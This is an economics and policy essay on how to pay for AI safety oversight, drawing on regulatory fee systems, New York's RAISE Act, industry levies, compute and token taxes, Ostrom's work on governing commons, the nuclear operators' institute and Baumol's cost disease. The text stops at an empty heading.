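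By law, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover approximately its whole budget, apart from certain excluded activities, from the companies it regulates. It doesn't negotiate these fees with the industry. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) subtracts $152.6 million for the exclusions from a budget of $971.5 million, which leaves $818.8 million after small billing adjustments.

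The NRC first charges for work that benefits a particular company, such as an inspection or a licence review, and expects $188.2 million from these service fees. Annual fees cover the remaining $630.6 million. Each of the 95 operating power reactors owes $5.554 million a year, and other licensees, such as fuel plants and hospitals, pay according to their category.

To calculate its hourly rate, the NRC divides the relevant costs by the hours its staff spend directly on regulatory work:

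$788.9 million / 2.343 million hours = $337 an hour

Less than half of the $788.9 million pays the staff who do that direct work. The rest pays for support and overhead, which don't shrink automatically when staff leave. In fiscal 2026, direct staff fell by about 121 and the hourly rate rose from $318 to $337. Companies can therefore pay more per hour to a regulator with less capacity.

Taxpayers cover the excluded costs, which include fee exemptions for nonprofit educational institutions, discounts for small companies, and some security work. They also cover the overhead left out of the $154 rate for developers of advanced reactors. So even a regulator that recovers "approximately 100 percent" of its costs uses tax money where a full fee would discourage something the government wants.

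A similar system could easily support a small AI regulator. If five developers split the $28 million that the administration requested for CAISI, each would pay $5.6 million, almost exactly one reactor's annual fee. But if one stopped building advanced models, the other four would each owe $7 million.

### New York's charge on AI developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act charges AI developers for their own oversight. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no developer has had to pay yet.

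Under section 1428(4) of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state's Department of Financial Services must charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" to cover "the operating expenses, including all direct and indirect costs", of administering the act's obligations.

A company is a large frontier developer if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It may not develop, deploy or operate such a model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share. If it doesn't pay on time, a new office in the department can, after a hearing, impose a penalty equal to the amount owed.

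The act sets no rate and no cap, and it doesn't define "pro rata". If the office cost $10 million a year and covered two developers, with revenues of $40 billion and $10 billion, they would pay $5 million each under equal shares, or $8 million and $2 million in proportion to revenue. The office can write rules, so it can define the term itself.

The money pays for administration. The office will receive developers' reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and from 2028 it will publish an annual report. The act doesn't direct the office to test models or fund safety research, so it leaves evaluation mostly to the developers and whomever they hire.

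California's SB 53 imposes nearly the same transparency duties but does not require developers to file a disclosure statement, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The Illinois law makes developers pay for audits, but they pay the auditors directly instead of funding a public office. New York's approach could face federal opposition. When Hochul signed the original act, Government Technology reported that under a new executive order, states could lose broadband funding if they did not comply with its limits on AI regulation.

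### An industry levy and the AI Assessment Fund

A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry, with the proceeds earmarked by law for a stated purpose. Unlike New York's charge, it does not have to match the cost of running an office, so it could also pay for evaluations and research.

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that is close to this model. It would pay assessors from contributions set at 0.05 percent of developers' AI capital spending. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. To qualify, assessors would need good security and a record of finding faults in AI systems by attacking them. The fund would move them to a different company after a set period, and they could report interference through a protected channel.

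As proposed, the fund depends on companies contributing voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the first members together and provide the initial capital. A developer with a $100 billion capital budget could save $50 million a year by staying out, which might make the others unwilling to pay. A government could solve this by making the contribution compulsory while leaving the nonprofit in charge of the money.

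A levy of 0.1 percent, twice the proposed rate, would raise a lot compared with current safety budgets. Suppose the companies it covered invested $500 billion in AI in 2026, an assumed figure equal to five companies at the top of Koivula and Tlaie's 2025 range:

$500 billion × 0.1% = $500 million

That would exceed Fox's estimate of global alignment spending and be about 18 times the administration's request for CAISI. A company investing $100 billion would pay $100 million, and one investing $19 billion would pay $19 million.

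Who pays depends on what is taxed. A levy on investment falls heavily on a new developer that is building data centers but has few customers. It also taxes the computers a company buys for safety tests at the same rate as its other computers. A levy on revenue spares the new developer until it has sales, and a company just above New York's $500 million threshold would owe only about $500,000 at 0.1 percent. But a revenue levy would miss a developer that keeps its best models for its own use, even though those models may need the most oversight. These distortions are small at 0.1 percent but would matter far more at 10 percent.

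### Taxes on compute and tokens

Governments could also tax AI more heavily to raise general revenue. Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) distinguishes taxes on equipment from taxes on consumption. A compute tax falls on chips and data centers, so it discourages companies from building them. A token tax falls on AI output. If only final consumers pay it, it works like a sales tax and leaves businesses free to produce things in the cheapest way.

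Without the exemption for businesses, a token tax can lead firms to choose more expensive ways of doing the same work. Suppose a law firm can do a piece of research with $100 of AI or $105 of a paralegal's time. A 10 percent tax raises the price of the AI to $110, so the firm uses the paralegal. The economy spends $5 more on the same research, and the government collects no token tax because the firm didn't buy the AI. Korinek and Lockwood would avoid this by collecting token taxes through existing value-added taxes (VATs), which already give businesses credit for the tax on what they buy.

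Falling prices make it hard to set the rate of a tax on tokens. A tax of ten cents per million tokens would add 10 percent to the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna, which is $1 per million. If the price fell to ten cents, the same tax would double it. A tax of 10 percent of the price would avoid this but would then raise only one cent per million tokens. A fixed tax per token would also encourage developers to use fewer, longer tokens, since they decide how their models divide text.

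Korinek and Lockwood consider taxes only as a source of revenue, not as a way to change behaviour. If each extra unit of compute creates $5 of expected harm to other people, a $5 tax on each unit makes the owner take that harm into account, and any resulting fall in investment is a benefit. But compute is a crude measure of harm, because the tax would be the same for a chip that runs weather forecasts, one that tests safeguards and one that trains a dangerous model.

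Other work on AI taxes mainly addresses how to replace lost revenue or share the gains from AI. *Position* (2026) argues for token taxes to keep public revenue stable as labor income shrinks. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds, in a theoretical model, that taxing AI becomes optimal when office workers and others in cognitive jobs start to consider manual work instead. The survey *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also discusses equity taxes, which companies would pay by giving the public an ownership stake. Unless a law earmarked some of the money from these taxes for evaluators, safety work would have to compete for it with pensions, schools and other public spending.

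### If wages and prices fall

Most rich countries rely heavily on taxes on wages. If AI does more of the work, more income may go to the owners of capital, such as companies' shareholders, and taxes on wages will raise a smaller share of national income. *Position* gives Korinek and Lockwood's formula for the most that a labor tax can raise:

maximum labor tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

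Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much people's taxable work responds to the tax. With α at 0.4 and ε at 0.5, the maximum is 0.6 / 1.3, or 46 percent of GDP. If α rises to 0.9, the maximum falls to 0.1 / 1.05, or 9.5 percent, and it approaches zero as α approaches 1.

A smaller share of GDP can still be more money. In an economy five times as large, 9.5 percent would be slightly more than 46 percent was before. But growth on that scale is far from certain, and the government might also have to support many people who had lost their wages.

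Falling prices don't necessarily reduce sales tax revenue. A 10 percent tax on a $100 market report raises $10, and if AI cuts the price of the report to $1, the tax raises ten cents. But the customer now has $99 to spend on something else, which the government can also tax. Revenue depends on people's total spending, not on the price of any one product. It falls if people's incomes fall, or if they spend the savings on things the government doesn't tax.

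For this reason, Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue as wages decline. They see a problem only later, when autonomous AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also describes consumption taxes as effective during the transition but says they may fail afterwards. For that later stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI systems' capital directly. In their simplest model, the best tax rate is about 4 percent, the rate at which people are commonly thought to discount the future. Under another set of assumptions, it is about 11 percent.

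Korinek and Lockwood also think current tax systems may be relatively well placed to cope. Many countries already have large VATs, and a corporate income tax could develop into a tax on AI capital. Companies can deduct depreciation and interest, so today's corporate taxes largely spare the normal return, which is the profit investors need to make an investment worthwhile. Profits above that level are called rents, and a government can tax them heavily without discouraging investment. The government can therefore tax AI companies' rents if they are large. If competition removes the rents, prices fall and customers can spend the savings on things the government taxes. According to the editor's note, Korinek has an unpaid position on an advisory council at Anthropic, and Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

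Governments have also invented new taxes after earlier economic upheavals. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, mentions the modern income tax in the early 20th century and the spread of VATs in the second half of that century, but notes that governments sometimes responded late.

A delay would hurt safety work funded by general taxation, since a government short of money may cut a small agency before it cuts pensions. Fees and levies on developers are less exposed to this risk because they are collected from the part of the economy that is growing.

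### Politics, slow budgets and capture

Politicians can cut safety budgets as easily as they create them. In March 2025 Fox argued that officials had little to gain from AI safety in the short term, because the public was paying little attention and governments feared losing a technological race. The public has since become more worried. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites a poll in which 57 percent of Americans said AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34 percent said the opposite. But it also points out that years of hostility towards social media companies have led to little regulation.

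An agency funded by fees still depends on lawmakers. The FDA's authority to collect drug fees expires on September 30, 2027, and without renewal the agency would lose most of its funding for drug review. Before past deadlines, the agency prepared layoff notices for thousands of reviewers, according to the industry group BIO (2026). At the end of fiscal 2025, the FDA had enough unspent fees to last about eleven and a half weeks.

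The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is equally exposed, even though the nuclear industry pays most of its budget. It attributes its loss of direct staff mainly to the federal government's deferred resignation program and other voluntary departures. Following a May 2025 executive order, it is also capping service fees for certain reviews to make costs predictable and speed up its staff's work. Annual fees cover whatever service fees don't, so if a review runs over its cap, other licensees may have to pay for the extra hours.

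Public agencies are also slow to put new money to use. The FDA had filled only one of four new reviewer positions in its main drug center by the end of fiscal 2025, and its unspent fees grew by $117 million that year. An AI agency would have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more, and a model might be obsolete before the agency had hired people to test it.

A five-year fee agreement adds to the delay. President Biden signed the current drug-fee law on September 30, 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An AI fee agreement on the same schedule would have set its goals before most people had used a chatbot and would still be in force today.

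The risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, depends partly on how many companies fund it. The FDA collected annual fees on 2,781 products in fiscal 2025, so most payers could not threaten its budget alone. If five developers funded an AI agency equally, each would provide a fifth of its budget. CNAS warns that one dominant AI company could become too big to fail and weaken the government's power over it. Such a company might also be the regulator's largest source of funds.

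A statutory fee formula like the NRC's can reduce this risk because it gives companies less to bargain over than the FDA's negotiations every five years. In slides from its *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, the FDA says those talks exclude policy and concern the review process and the resources it needs. But when companies influence review deadlines, they also affect how thorough the reviews can be.

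### Companies and computing abroad

A developer may move to avoid a charge, but this is harder when the government charges for access to customers than when it charges for production. New York's act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. A developer that moved its offices to Texas would still have to pay its share unless it also gave up its New York customers.

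A company can avoid a compute tax by building its next data center in another country and serving the same customers from there. A one-time tax of 0.1 percent on a $10 billion data center would cost $10 million, which is unlikely to change where the company builds it. A 10 percent tax would cost $1 billion, which might well change that decision. Large taxes meant to replace lost tax revenue are therefore much more likely to drive computing abroad than small levies that pay for oversight.

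The United States can impose charges more freely than most countries because so much of the world's AI depends on its chips and data centers. CNAS recommends attaching basic safety and security conditions to the approval of AI infrastructure, and one condition could be a contribution to shared testing. But CNAS also wants the country to keep most advanced computing at home, and a heavy tax would make that harder.

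Even if no company relocates, governments have a free-rider problem of their own. Suppose a research program costs $10 billion a year and brings the world $60 billion in benefits. A country that receives a quarter of the benefits gains $15 billion, so it should fund the program even if no other country helps. A country that receives 4 percent gains only $2.4 billion, so it would not fund the program alone. If the world consisted of twenty-five such countries, the program would still be worth six times its cost, but each country would prefer to let the others pay, and there is no world government to tax them.

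Countries would therefore have to reach a voluntary agreement, as the twenty developers did without a state to compel them. Fox suggests that governments without advanced AI could join the Global Alignment Fund in return for access to leading models. Non-contributors could not get this access, so governments would have a reason to pay. But the offer depends on the companies that own those models and the governments that control their export.

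## The view that users and producers can fund it together as a commons

Twenty-five countries without a world government would have to write and enforce their own agreement, as would twenty developers without a law to compel them. Elinor Ostrom studied farmers, herders and fishers who had done this, some for centuries. In an AI commons, the companies that build AI systems and the people who use them would set their own rules for safety work, divide the cost, and check that everyone pays.

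### Markets, states and a third possibility

The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gains the full value of an extra animal but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing. Some scholars concluded that only the state could protect such resources, and others that only private ownership could. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) called both claims too sweeping.

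Her argument about the state starts with two herders. Each earns 10 if both limit their herds and 0 if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1, so each has a reason to overgraze whatever the other does. An official who always fines overgrazers 2 solves the problem. But suppose the official is right only 70 percent of the time, and so fines 70 percent of overgrazers and 30 percent of herders who obey the limit. If the other herder obeys, the average earnings are

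obeying: 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 9.4

overgrazing: 11 − 0.7 × 2 = 9.6

Both herders therefore overgraze, and each loses 1.4 on average after fines. They would do better with no official. In this example, the official has to be right more than 75 percent of the time to do any good.

Private ownership also has drawbacks. If the herders divide the meadow, they have to pay for fences, and in a year when rain falls on only one half, the herder with the dry half could have no grass. Fish and flowing water are even harder to divide.

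Ostrom's alternative is a contract that the herders write themselves and pay someone to enforce. If they share the cost equally, the contract is worth having as long as each share is less than 10. The herders also see each other's animals every day, so they have better information than a distant official. Ostrom compares the arrangement to professional sports leagues, which hire private monitors to enforce their rules. She presents it as one possible solution and also describes groups that tried to govern themselves and failed.

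### Who guarded the water in eastern Spain

Eighty-four irrigators who shared two canals in Valencia met in 1435 to approve formal rules. The rules covered who could draw water, how to share it in dry years, who would maintain the canals, and what fines offenders would pay. Farmers there still governed their canals in much the same way when Ostrom wrote.

When water is low, it reaches the farms in a fixed order. On their turn, farmers can take as much as their crops need but can't waste any, and those who aren't ready miss their turn. The next farmer in line therefore waits by the canal and can easily see if the neighbour takes too long. This monitoring takes almost no extra effort because the farmer has to be there anyway.

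The farmers on each canal also elect a chief official, the syndic, who must farm land that the canal serves. The syndic employs guards to patrol the canal, and the farmers pay for them through fees that rise with the amount of water each receives. Anyone can challenge a guard, a syndic or another farmer at a water court that meets every Thursday outside Valencia's cathedral. The court works without lawyers and decides on the spot.

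Surviving books of fines from Castellón, which had a similar system, list 441 fines against farmers who broke the rules in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards made about two-thirds of the accusations, and farmers made the rest. The syndic received two-thirds of each fine and the accuser one-third, so both had a reason to catch offenders. Yet the fines were a few pennies at most, far below what the rules allowed.

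Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 households each had 25 chances a year to steal water. The books record about 200 thefts a year:

200 / (1,000 × 25) = 0.8 percent

Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, farmers stole on only 3.2 percent of their opportunities.

Small fines worked, in Ostrom's account, because most farmers were willing to obey as long as others did. A farmer who got caught learned that the guards were catching other people too. A large fine might have turned someone who stole once in desperation against the system. Ostrom also explains why farmers watched each other, even though everybody shares the benefit when one person catches a thief. A farmer who saw no cheating learned that it was safe to keep obeying the rules.

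### Eight design principles

Ostrom compared the Spanish canals with long-lived commons in Switzerland, Japan and the Philippines. Their specific rules differed greatly, but they shared seven features, and the larger systems had an eighth in common.

| Principle | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | People know who may use the resource and where it ends | In the Swiss village of Törbel, an outsider who bought land gained no right to the shared pasture |
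| Rules that fit the place | Limits on use suit local conditions and match what users contribute | Alicante auctions water because its dam shows how much there is, while Valencia's farmers take turns |
| Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Törbel's citizens vote on the village statutes |
| Monitoring | The monitors are users themselves or answer to them | Valencia's guards work for the farmers |
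| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start low and rise for serious or repeated offences | In Japanese villages, penalties ranged from a little cash or rice wine to banishment |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Valencia's water court meets weekly |
| Right to organize | The government doesn't overrule the users' institutions | Fishers can enforce their own rules if officials accept them |
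| Nested layers | Small groups handle local matters and join together for larger ones | Valencia's canals govern themselves, but their syndics decide together when to start low-water measures |

Ostrom picked these cases because they had lasted, so we cannot learn from them how many groups followed the same principles and failed. She called the list speculative and did not claim that every principle was necessary. Other researchers later checked the list against about a hundred studies of commons published after her book, and roughly two-thirds of the studies supported it. They found some of the studies in the library of Ostrom's own research workshop, which may have made the sample more favourable to her list. They also proposed splitting three of the principles in two. For example, they separated the boundaries of the group from the boundaries of the resource, because a group can know exactly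 who its members are without knowing where its fishing ground ends.

Comparing commons with government systems of the same kind is a better test. *Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) describes Wai Fung Lam's analysis of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some governed by farmers and others by a national agency. The farmers' systems were in better repair, delivered water more reliably and produced larger harvests, even after Lam adjusted for differences in their environments. The form of governance explained more of the variation than the size of the system or its terrain. Better engineering doesn't explain the farmers' advantage, since many of their dams were made of mud, trees and stones.

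### Talk, fines and forests

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of talking from the effect of punishment. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested each alone and then both together. Ostrom (2005) describes the basic game, in which eight people each received 10 tokens per round. A token kept out of the shared resource earned 5 cents. If the group put X tokens into the resource, it earned a total of

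23X − 0.25X² cents

and each player received a share in proportion to the tokens they had put in. The group did best with 36 tokens in the resource, when each player earned about 91 cents a round. But a player who had put in four of those 36 tokens could add a fifth and earn almost 13 cents from it instead of 5, while the other players lost 8 cents between them. If everyone reasons this way, the group ends up with 64 tokens in the resource, and each player earns only 66 cents.

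Without communication, the players made 37 percent of the maximum profit, close to the predicted level of about 40 percent. Profit here means earnings above what the same tokens would have made elsewhere. When each player had 25 tokens, they could overuse the resource more, and average profit was −3 percent.

The results improved greatly when players could talk face to face between rounds, even though nobody could enforce a promise. When players couldn't talk but could pay a fee to fine someone else, they did so often enough to reduce overuse, but the fees and fines cost more than the group gained. Groups that talked first and chose their own system of fines earned 90 percent of the maximum, even after subtracting the fines. Since these groups chose to have fines, they may have been more cooperative from the start.

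Later experiments also found that communication helps more than punishment. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that letting players punish one another did not increase the yield of a shared resource, while informal agreements worked better. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a similar result from an experiment, with Ostrom among its researchers, in which players harvested on-screen tokens that could run out. This suggests that AI developers should agree on rules before paying for enforcement, although people playing for a few dollars may keep promises that a company with billions at stake would break.

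The same behaviour appears among people who depend on a real resource. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld studied 49 groups that manage forests in Ethiopia (*Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, 2010). They used an experiment to identify "conditional cooperators", people who contribute more when others do. They also asked members how much time they spent monitoring the forest, and measured the forest's condition. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, and monitoring was one of the main ways conditional cooperators kept others from cheating. Time spent on patrol is a contribution to a shared good, even though no money changes hands.

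These results are correlations, and a thriving forest might also make people more cooperative. But in later research on Ethiopian forests, Rustagi found better outcomes for young broadleaf trees, which cattle like to eat, but not for conifers, which they avoid. If better soil or more rain were the cause, the conifers should have benefited too. Success required both formal rules and civic-minded members willing to enforce them.

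### What people can use up in safety work

Users of a commons may take too much from it or contribute too little to its upkeep. A published safety finding has only the second problem, because one developer can use it without leaving less for another. When Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom extended commons theory to knowledge, they separated ideas, which any number of people can use, from the documents that record them and the facilities that store those documents, which somebody has to maintain.

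*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a related distinction between open access, where anyone can take what they want, and a governed commons, which has members and rules. The shared resource could be a body of text, a trained model or an allocation of computing power. Limiting how much each member takes makes sense for computing power, since one member's use leaves less for the others. For a published test suite, a limit would only exclude users, such as the university, that could have used it at no extra cost. A knowledge commons therefore has more need of rules about who must contribute than of rules about who may use the result.

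Other parts of safety work are more like Ostrom's pastures, where one person's use leaves less for others. arXiv's limit of two papers a month rations reviewers' time. Secret test questions also get used up as developers see them.

Suppose five developers share a pool of 1,000 secret questions, and each evaluation reveals 50 of them. The pool is enough for 20 evaluations, or four per developer. If one developer runs eight, only 12 are left for the other four, or three each. Törbel's villagers handled this kind of problem by requiring owners who sent more cows to the summer pasture to contribute more work or money to its upkeep. Similarly, each developer could pay to replace the questions it used, and nobody would have to estimate how much each developer benefited. If a new question costs $500, each developer would pay $25,000 per evaluation.

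Public trust is harder to manage this way. An accident at one company can make people distrust the whole industry, including careful developers, but nobody can measure how much trust was lost and bill the company responsible.

In *The Zero Marginal Cost Society* (2014), Jeremy Rifkin argues more broadly that as marginal costs approach zero, people will produce and share more goods through a "collaborative commons" instead of buying them from companies. Many people already share software and information this way, but someone still has to pay the fixed costs, such as the $10 million for the test suite. With 10,000 users, the average share would be $1,000, but each user would know that the suite could survive without their contribution. Rifkin's argument doesn't apply to expert review, because each additional review takes more of an expert's time.

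### Would frontier developers form a commons?

Ostrom suggested a way to predict whether users will adopt new rules. Each user compares the benefit under the new rules, BN, with the benefit under the old ones, BO. The user has a reason to support the change if

BN − BO > C₁ + C₂ + C₃

C₁ is the cost of negotiating the rules, C₂ is the short-term cost of adapting to them, and C₃ is the long-term cost of monitoring and maintaining the system.

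Suppose five developers are considering a shared inspector, and each expects to gain $20 million from greater public trust and fewer accidents. Negotiation would cost each developer $3 million, adaptation $5 million, and monitoring $2 million, leaving each with a net gain of $10 million. For comparison, a fifth of METR's 2025 budget was only about $1.6 million. But if the leading developer fears that inspectors will leak its methods, it might put the cost of monitoring at $15 million. Its total cost would then be $23 million, more than its expected gain, and it would refuse. If its absence cut the benefit to the other four to $8 million each, less than their $10 million in costs, they would refuse too.

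Frontier developers do meet several of the conditions for cooperation that Ostrom lists in *Reformulating the Commons*. They deal with one another repeatedly, and their income depends on the technology whose reputation they share. There are also few of them, so each one's contribution matters and a refusal to pay is easy to notice.

The boundaries are less clear because a new company can reach the frontier, and people can modify an open-weight model after its developer releases it. If the club's rules are expensive to follow, an outsider that ignores them can charge less.

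Rivalry makes cooperation harder too. Ostrom's farmers expected their grandchildren to work the same land, so an investment could benefit their families for generations. A developer that fears losing its lead within months has less reason to make sacrifices for future benefits. Developers also can't watch each other train models, whereas in Valencia the farmer most worried about cheating stood next to the person who might cheat. An inspector such as METR, which has already examined four companies' internal models, could watch on behalf of all developers, but only if they gave it access.

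Small fines also make less sense when one violation can do enormous harm. Ostrom describes how farmers in the Japanese village of Shiwa were strongly tempted to break the dikes and steal water during a severe drought. The villagers did not trust even the usual guards, so all the adult men patrolled together every night until the drought ended. Castellón's canals could survive an occasional theft, but if one unsafe AI system could cause a catastrophe, developers would need monitoring that caught nearly every violation.

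Developers may also need permission to cooperate, because competition law restricts agreements among rivals. Companies could use a safety agreement to delay products or keep prices high, so governments would have to let developers share tests and findings without letting them form a cartel.

The most serious difference is that much of the harm falls on outsiders. Ostrom's inequality includes only the costs and benefits of the people who make the rules. If a safety rule would cost each developer $5 million more than the developer gained from it but save the public $1 billion, all five developers would reject it, even if they trusted each other completely.

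*From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes Ostrom's principles as "alignment operators" that reduce destructive competition within a group. It uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that can separate selection within groups from selection between them. On this account, the principles favour cooperation that makes the group more successful. But a group of developers could also succeed by agreeing on lenient tests.

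One remedy is to let outsiders help make the rules. *Prompt Commons* (2025) applies Ostrom's principles to the instructions that people give AI systems used in city planning. Participants declare which interest group they belong to, and if a group vetoes an instruction, the others have a fixed time to correct the problem and explain their decision publicly. In its tests, collective control helped keep a range of views in the results, while instructions written by individuals could make the results less neutral. A safety commons could give customers and the public votes on what to test, but they would be harder to organize than five developers, and many could free ride on the few who took part.

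### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies built a club of this kind after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979. They feared that another accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant in the country. Their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations charges members dues and inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other companies. It rates the plants and shares lessons from accidents and near misses. Executives of the other companies learn how a plant has performed, and the industry's mutual insurer can charge more to cover a poorly rated plant.

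The institute therefore has several features that Ostrom would recognize: a clear list of members, monitors who answer to them, and penalties that start with embarrassment in front of colleagues. It also solves a funding problem that liability leaves open, because a company that pays for an inspection at another company's plant is helping to protect its own business.

But nuclear companies had an easier task than AI developers do. In 1979 most of them were local monopolies whose regulators let them recover approved costs from customers, so sharing a safety method didn't help a competitor take their business. They also operated a limited number of large plants that inspectors could visit.

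A regulator also backed up the industry's peer pressure. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute had already criticized the plant's management but had not brought about the necessary changes. The threat of closure gave companies a stronger reason to listen to their peers, and the regulator could act on it even if all of them disagreed.

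The Frontier Model Forum already gives AI developers a place to negotiate, and its AI Safety Fund has pooled some of their money. An institute like the nuclear industry's would also need the right to inspect its members and a penalty they fear. It might have to keep some findings confidential, because companies are more willing to admit mistakes to colleagues than to customers or the press. But the nuclear institute keeps its plant ratings private, so the public can't use them to judge how strict the institute is. An AI institute could publish its methods, the number of serious faults it found, and how quickly members fixed them, without revealing how the models work.

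## Can a richer economy afford oversight whose relative price keeps rising?

An institute like the nuclear operators' would have to pay inspectors every year. If AI speeds up the writing of code and reports more than it speeds up inspection, each inspection will keep getting more expensive relative to what AI produces. Economists call this the Baumol effect and first described it in the performing arts. It would occur whether customers, taxpayers or developers paid the inspectors.

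### Why live music keeps getting more expensive

William Baumol and William Bowen studied the finances of theatres and orchestras in *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma* (1966). A half-hour piece for five horn players takes two and a half hours of labor, and audiences would not want it played twice as fast. As factories produce more per hour, they pay higher wages. Orchestras have to raise pay too, or musicians will eventually leave for other work, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods.

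Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, expressed this as a model with two sectors. An hour of labor in the slow sector always produces the same amount, a. In the fast sector, output per hour starts at b and grows at a rate r, so after t years it is b × e^(rt). Workers can change sectors, so both sectors pay the same wage, W. If labor is the only cost, a unit costs the wage divided by output per hour:

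slow sector: W / a

fast sector: W / (b × e^(rt))

slow cost / fast cost = (b / a) × e^(rt)

The wage cancels out, so the relative cost of the slow sector's output grows at rate r. If the slow sector's productivity also grows, at rate s, the relative cost grows at r − s. For example, if productivity grows by 3 percent a year in factories and 1 percent in inspection, the relative price of an inspection doubles about every 35 years. Baumol's examples of slow work included teaching, policing and city inspection services.

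### Ten times as many checked units

Suppose a small program takes one hour to write and 0.1 hours to check. AI then cuts the writing time to 0.01 hours but doesn't speed up the check.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make a unit | 1 | 0.01 |
| Hours to check a unit | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Checking as a share of total cost | 9% | 91% |
| Checked units from 1,100 hours of labor | 1,000 | 10,000 |
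| Saving from skipping the check | 9% | 91% |

A check now costs a hundred times as much relative to making a unit, yet the same labor produces ten times as many checked units. Baumol argued in later work, including the book *The Cost Disease* (2012), that the slow sector gets expensive only because productivity is rising elsewhere, and that those gains also make society rich enough to pay for it.

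The gains have a limit, because even if making a unit took no time, 1,100 hours would be enough to check only 11,000 units. Baumol's 1967 model has a similar limit. If people insist on a fixed ratio between the two sectors' output, almost all workers eventually move to the slow sector and growth falls towards zero, though output never falls.

An individual firm, though, has more incentive to skip checks as AI makes production cheaper. At $100 an hour, a checked unit used to cost $110 and now costs $11, including $10 for the check. A firm that skipped the check could once undercut a careful rival by only 9 percent, but can now undercut it by 91 percent. If the firm's only penalty for a faulty unit is to refund the price, it also has less to lose. The check used to pay for itself if it caught a fault in at least one unit in 11, but now it would have to catch a fault in at least ten units in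 11. The customer may lose as much from a fault as before, but the refund has shrunk with the price. A contract that limits liability to what the customer paid, as OpenAI's standard terms do, therefore gives less protection as AI gets cheaper.

The tenfold gain also depends on people moving from making units to checking them. Before AI, 1,000 of the 1,100 hours went to making and 100 to checking, whereas afterwards 100 go to making and 1,000 to checking. If the people who made the units can't learn to check them, the original 100 hours of checking will still cover only 1,000 units, however many AI can make.

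### A rich country with a poor inspector

Baumol was much gloomier in 1967, because he was writing about city budgets. Cities spend most of their money on services whose productivity grows slowly, so their costs rise every year even if they do no more than before. Reform mayors looked for waste and corruption behind the deficits, but cutting these didn't save enough. A city that raised taxes could lose residents and businesses to its suburbs. Baumol concluded that cities could not solve the problem alone and favoured a plan for federal help.

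If wages rise by 5 percent a year and a public AI evaluator's budget stays the same, after ten years the evaluator can pay for only 61 percent as many hours of work. A growing economy would generate enough tax revenue to make up the difference, but lawmakers would have to vote to spend it on the evaluator. They may be reluctant to pay more each year for the same number of inspections.

Private buyers can also struggle to pay for oversight. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* raises the question of what could be done when incomes are unequal and poorer people cannot afford personal services whose prices keep rising. Similarly, a small charity might be able to afford $1 for AI legal advice but not $100 for a lawyer to review it.

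Baumol expected services with slow productivity growth to fare differently from one another. People keep buying some, such as education, despite the rising price. Others shrink into luxuries, like handmade furniture, or survive on donations and taxes. Amateurs take over others, though Baumol considered them a poor substitute for professionals in many fields. AI oversight could follow any of these paths. Banks, for example, may keep paying for it while ordinary customers rely on volunteers.

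### What happened to slow industries

Nordhaus (2008) tested the theory in *Baumol's Diseases*, using American industry data from 1948 to 2001. As predicted, prices rose faster in technologically stagnant industries than in the rest of the economy. Those industries' real output also fell relative to the rest. Americans could have afforded to keep buying it in the old proportion, but they chose not to. If they treat checking the same way, the number of checks could reach a record high while the share of AI output checked falls.

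*The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) cites estimates that prices of health care, education and personal services have grown 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points a year faster than those of consumer goods since 1950. Over 75 years, this multiplies their relative price by 1.6 to 2.6. Slow productivity growth may not explain all of the increase, since regulation, insurance and better quality can also raise the price of health care.

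AI could widen the gap much faster. If AI prices kept falling 5-fold to 10-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimated, the relative price of a fully manual check would rise more in one year than the relative price of health care has since 1950. This applies only to work that AI does from start to finish. If a person still spends an hour preparing each unit, cheaper tokens hardly reduce the total cost.

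### Complements and substitutes

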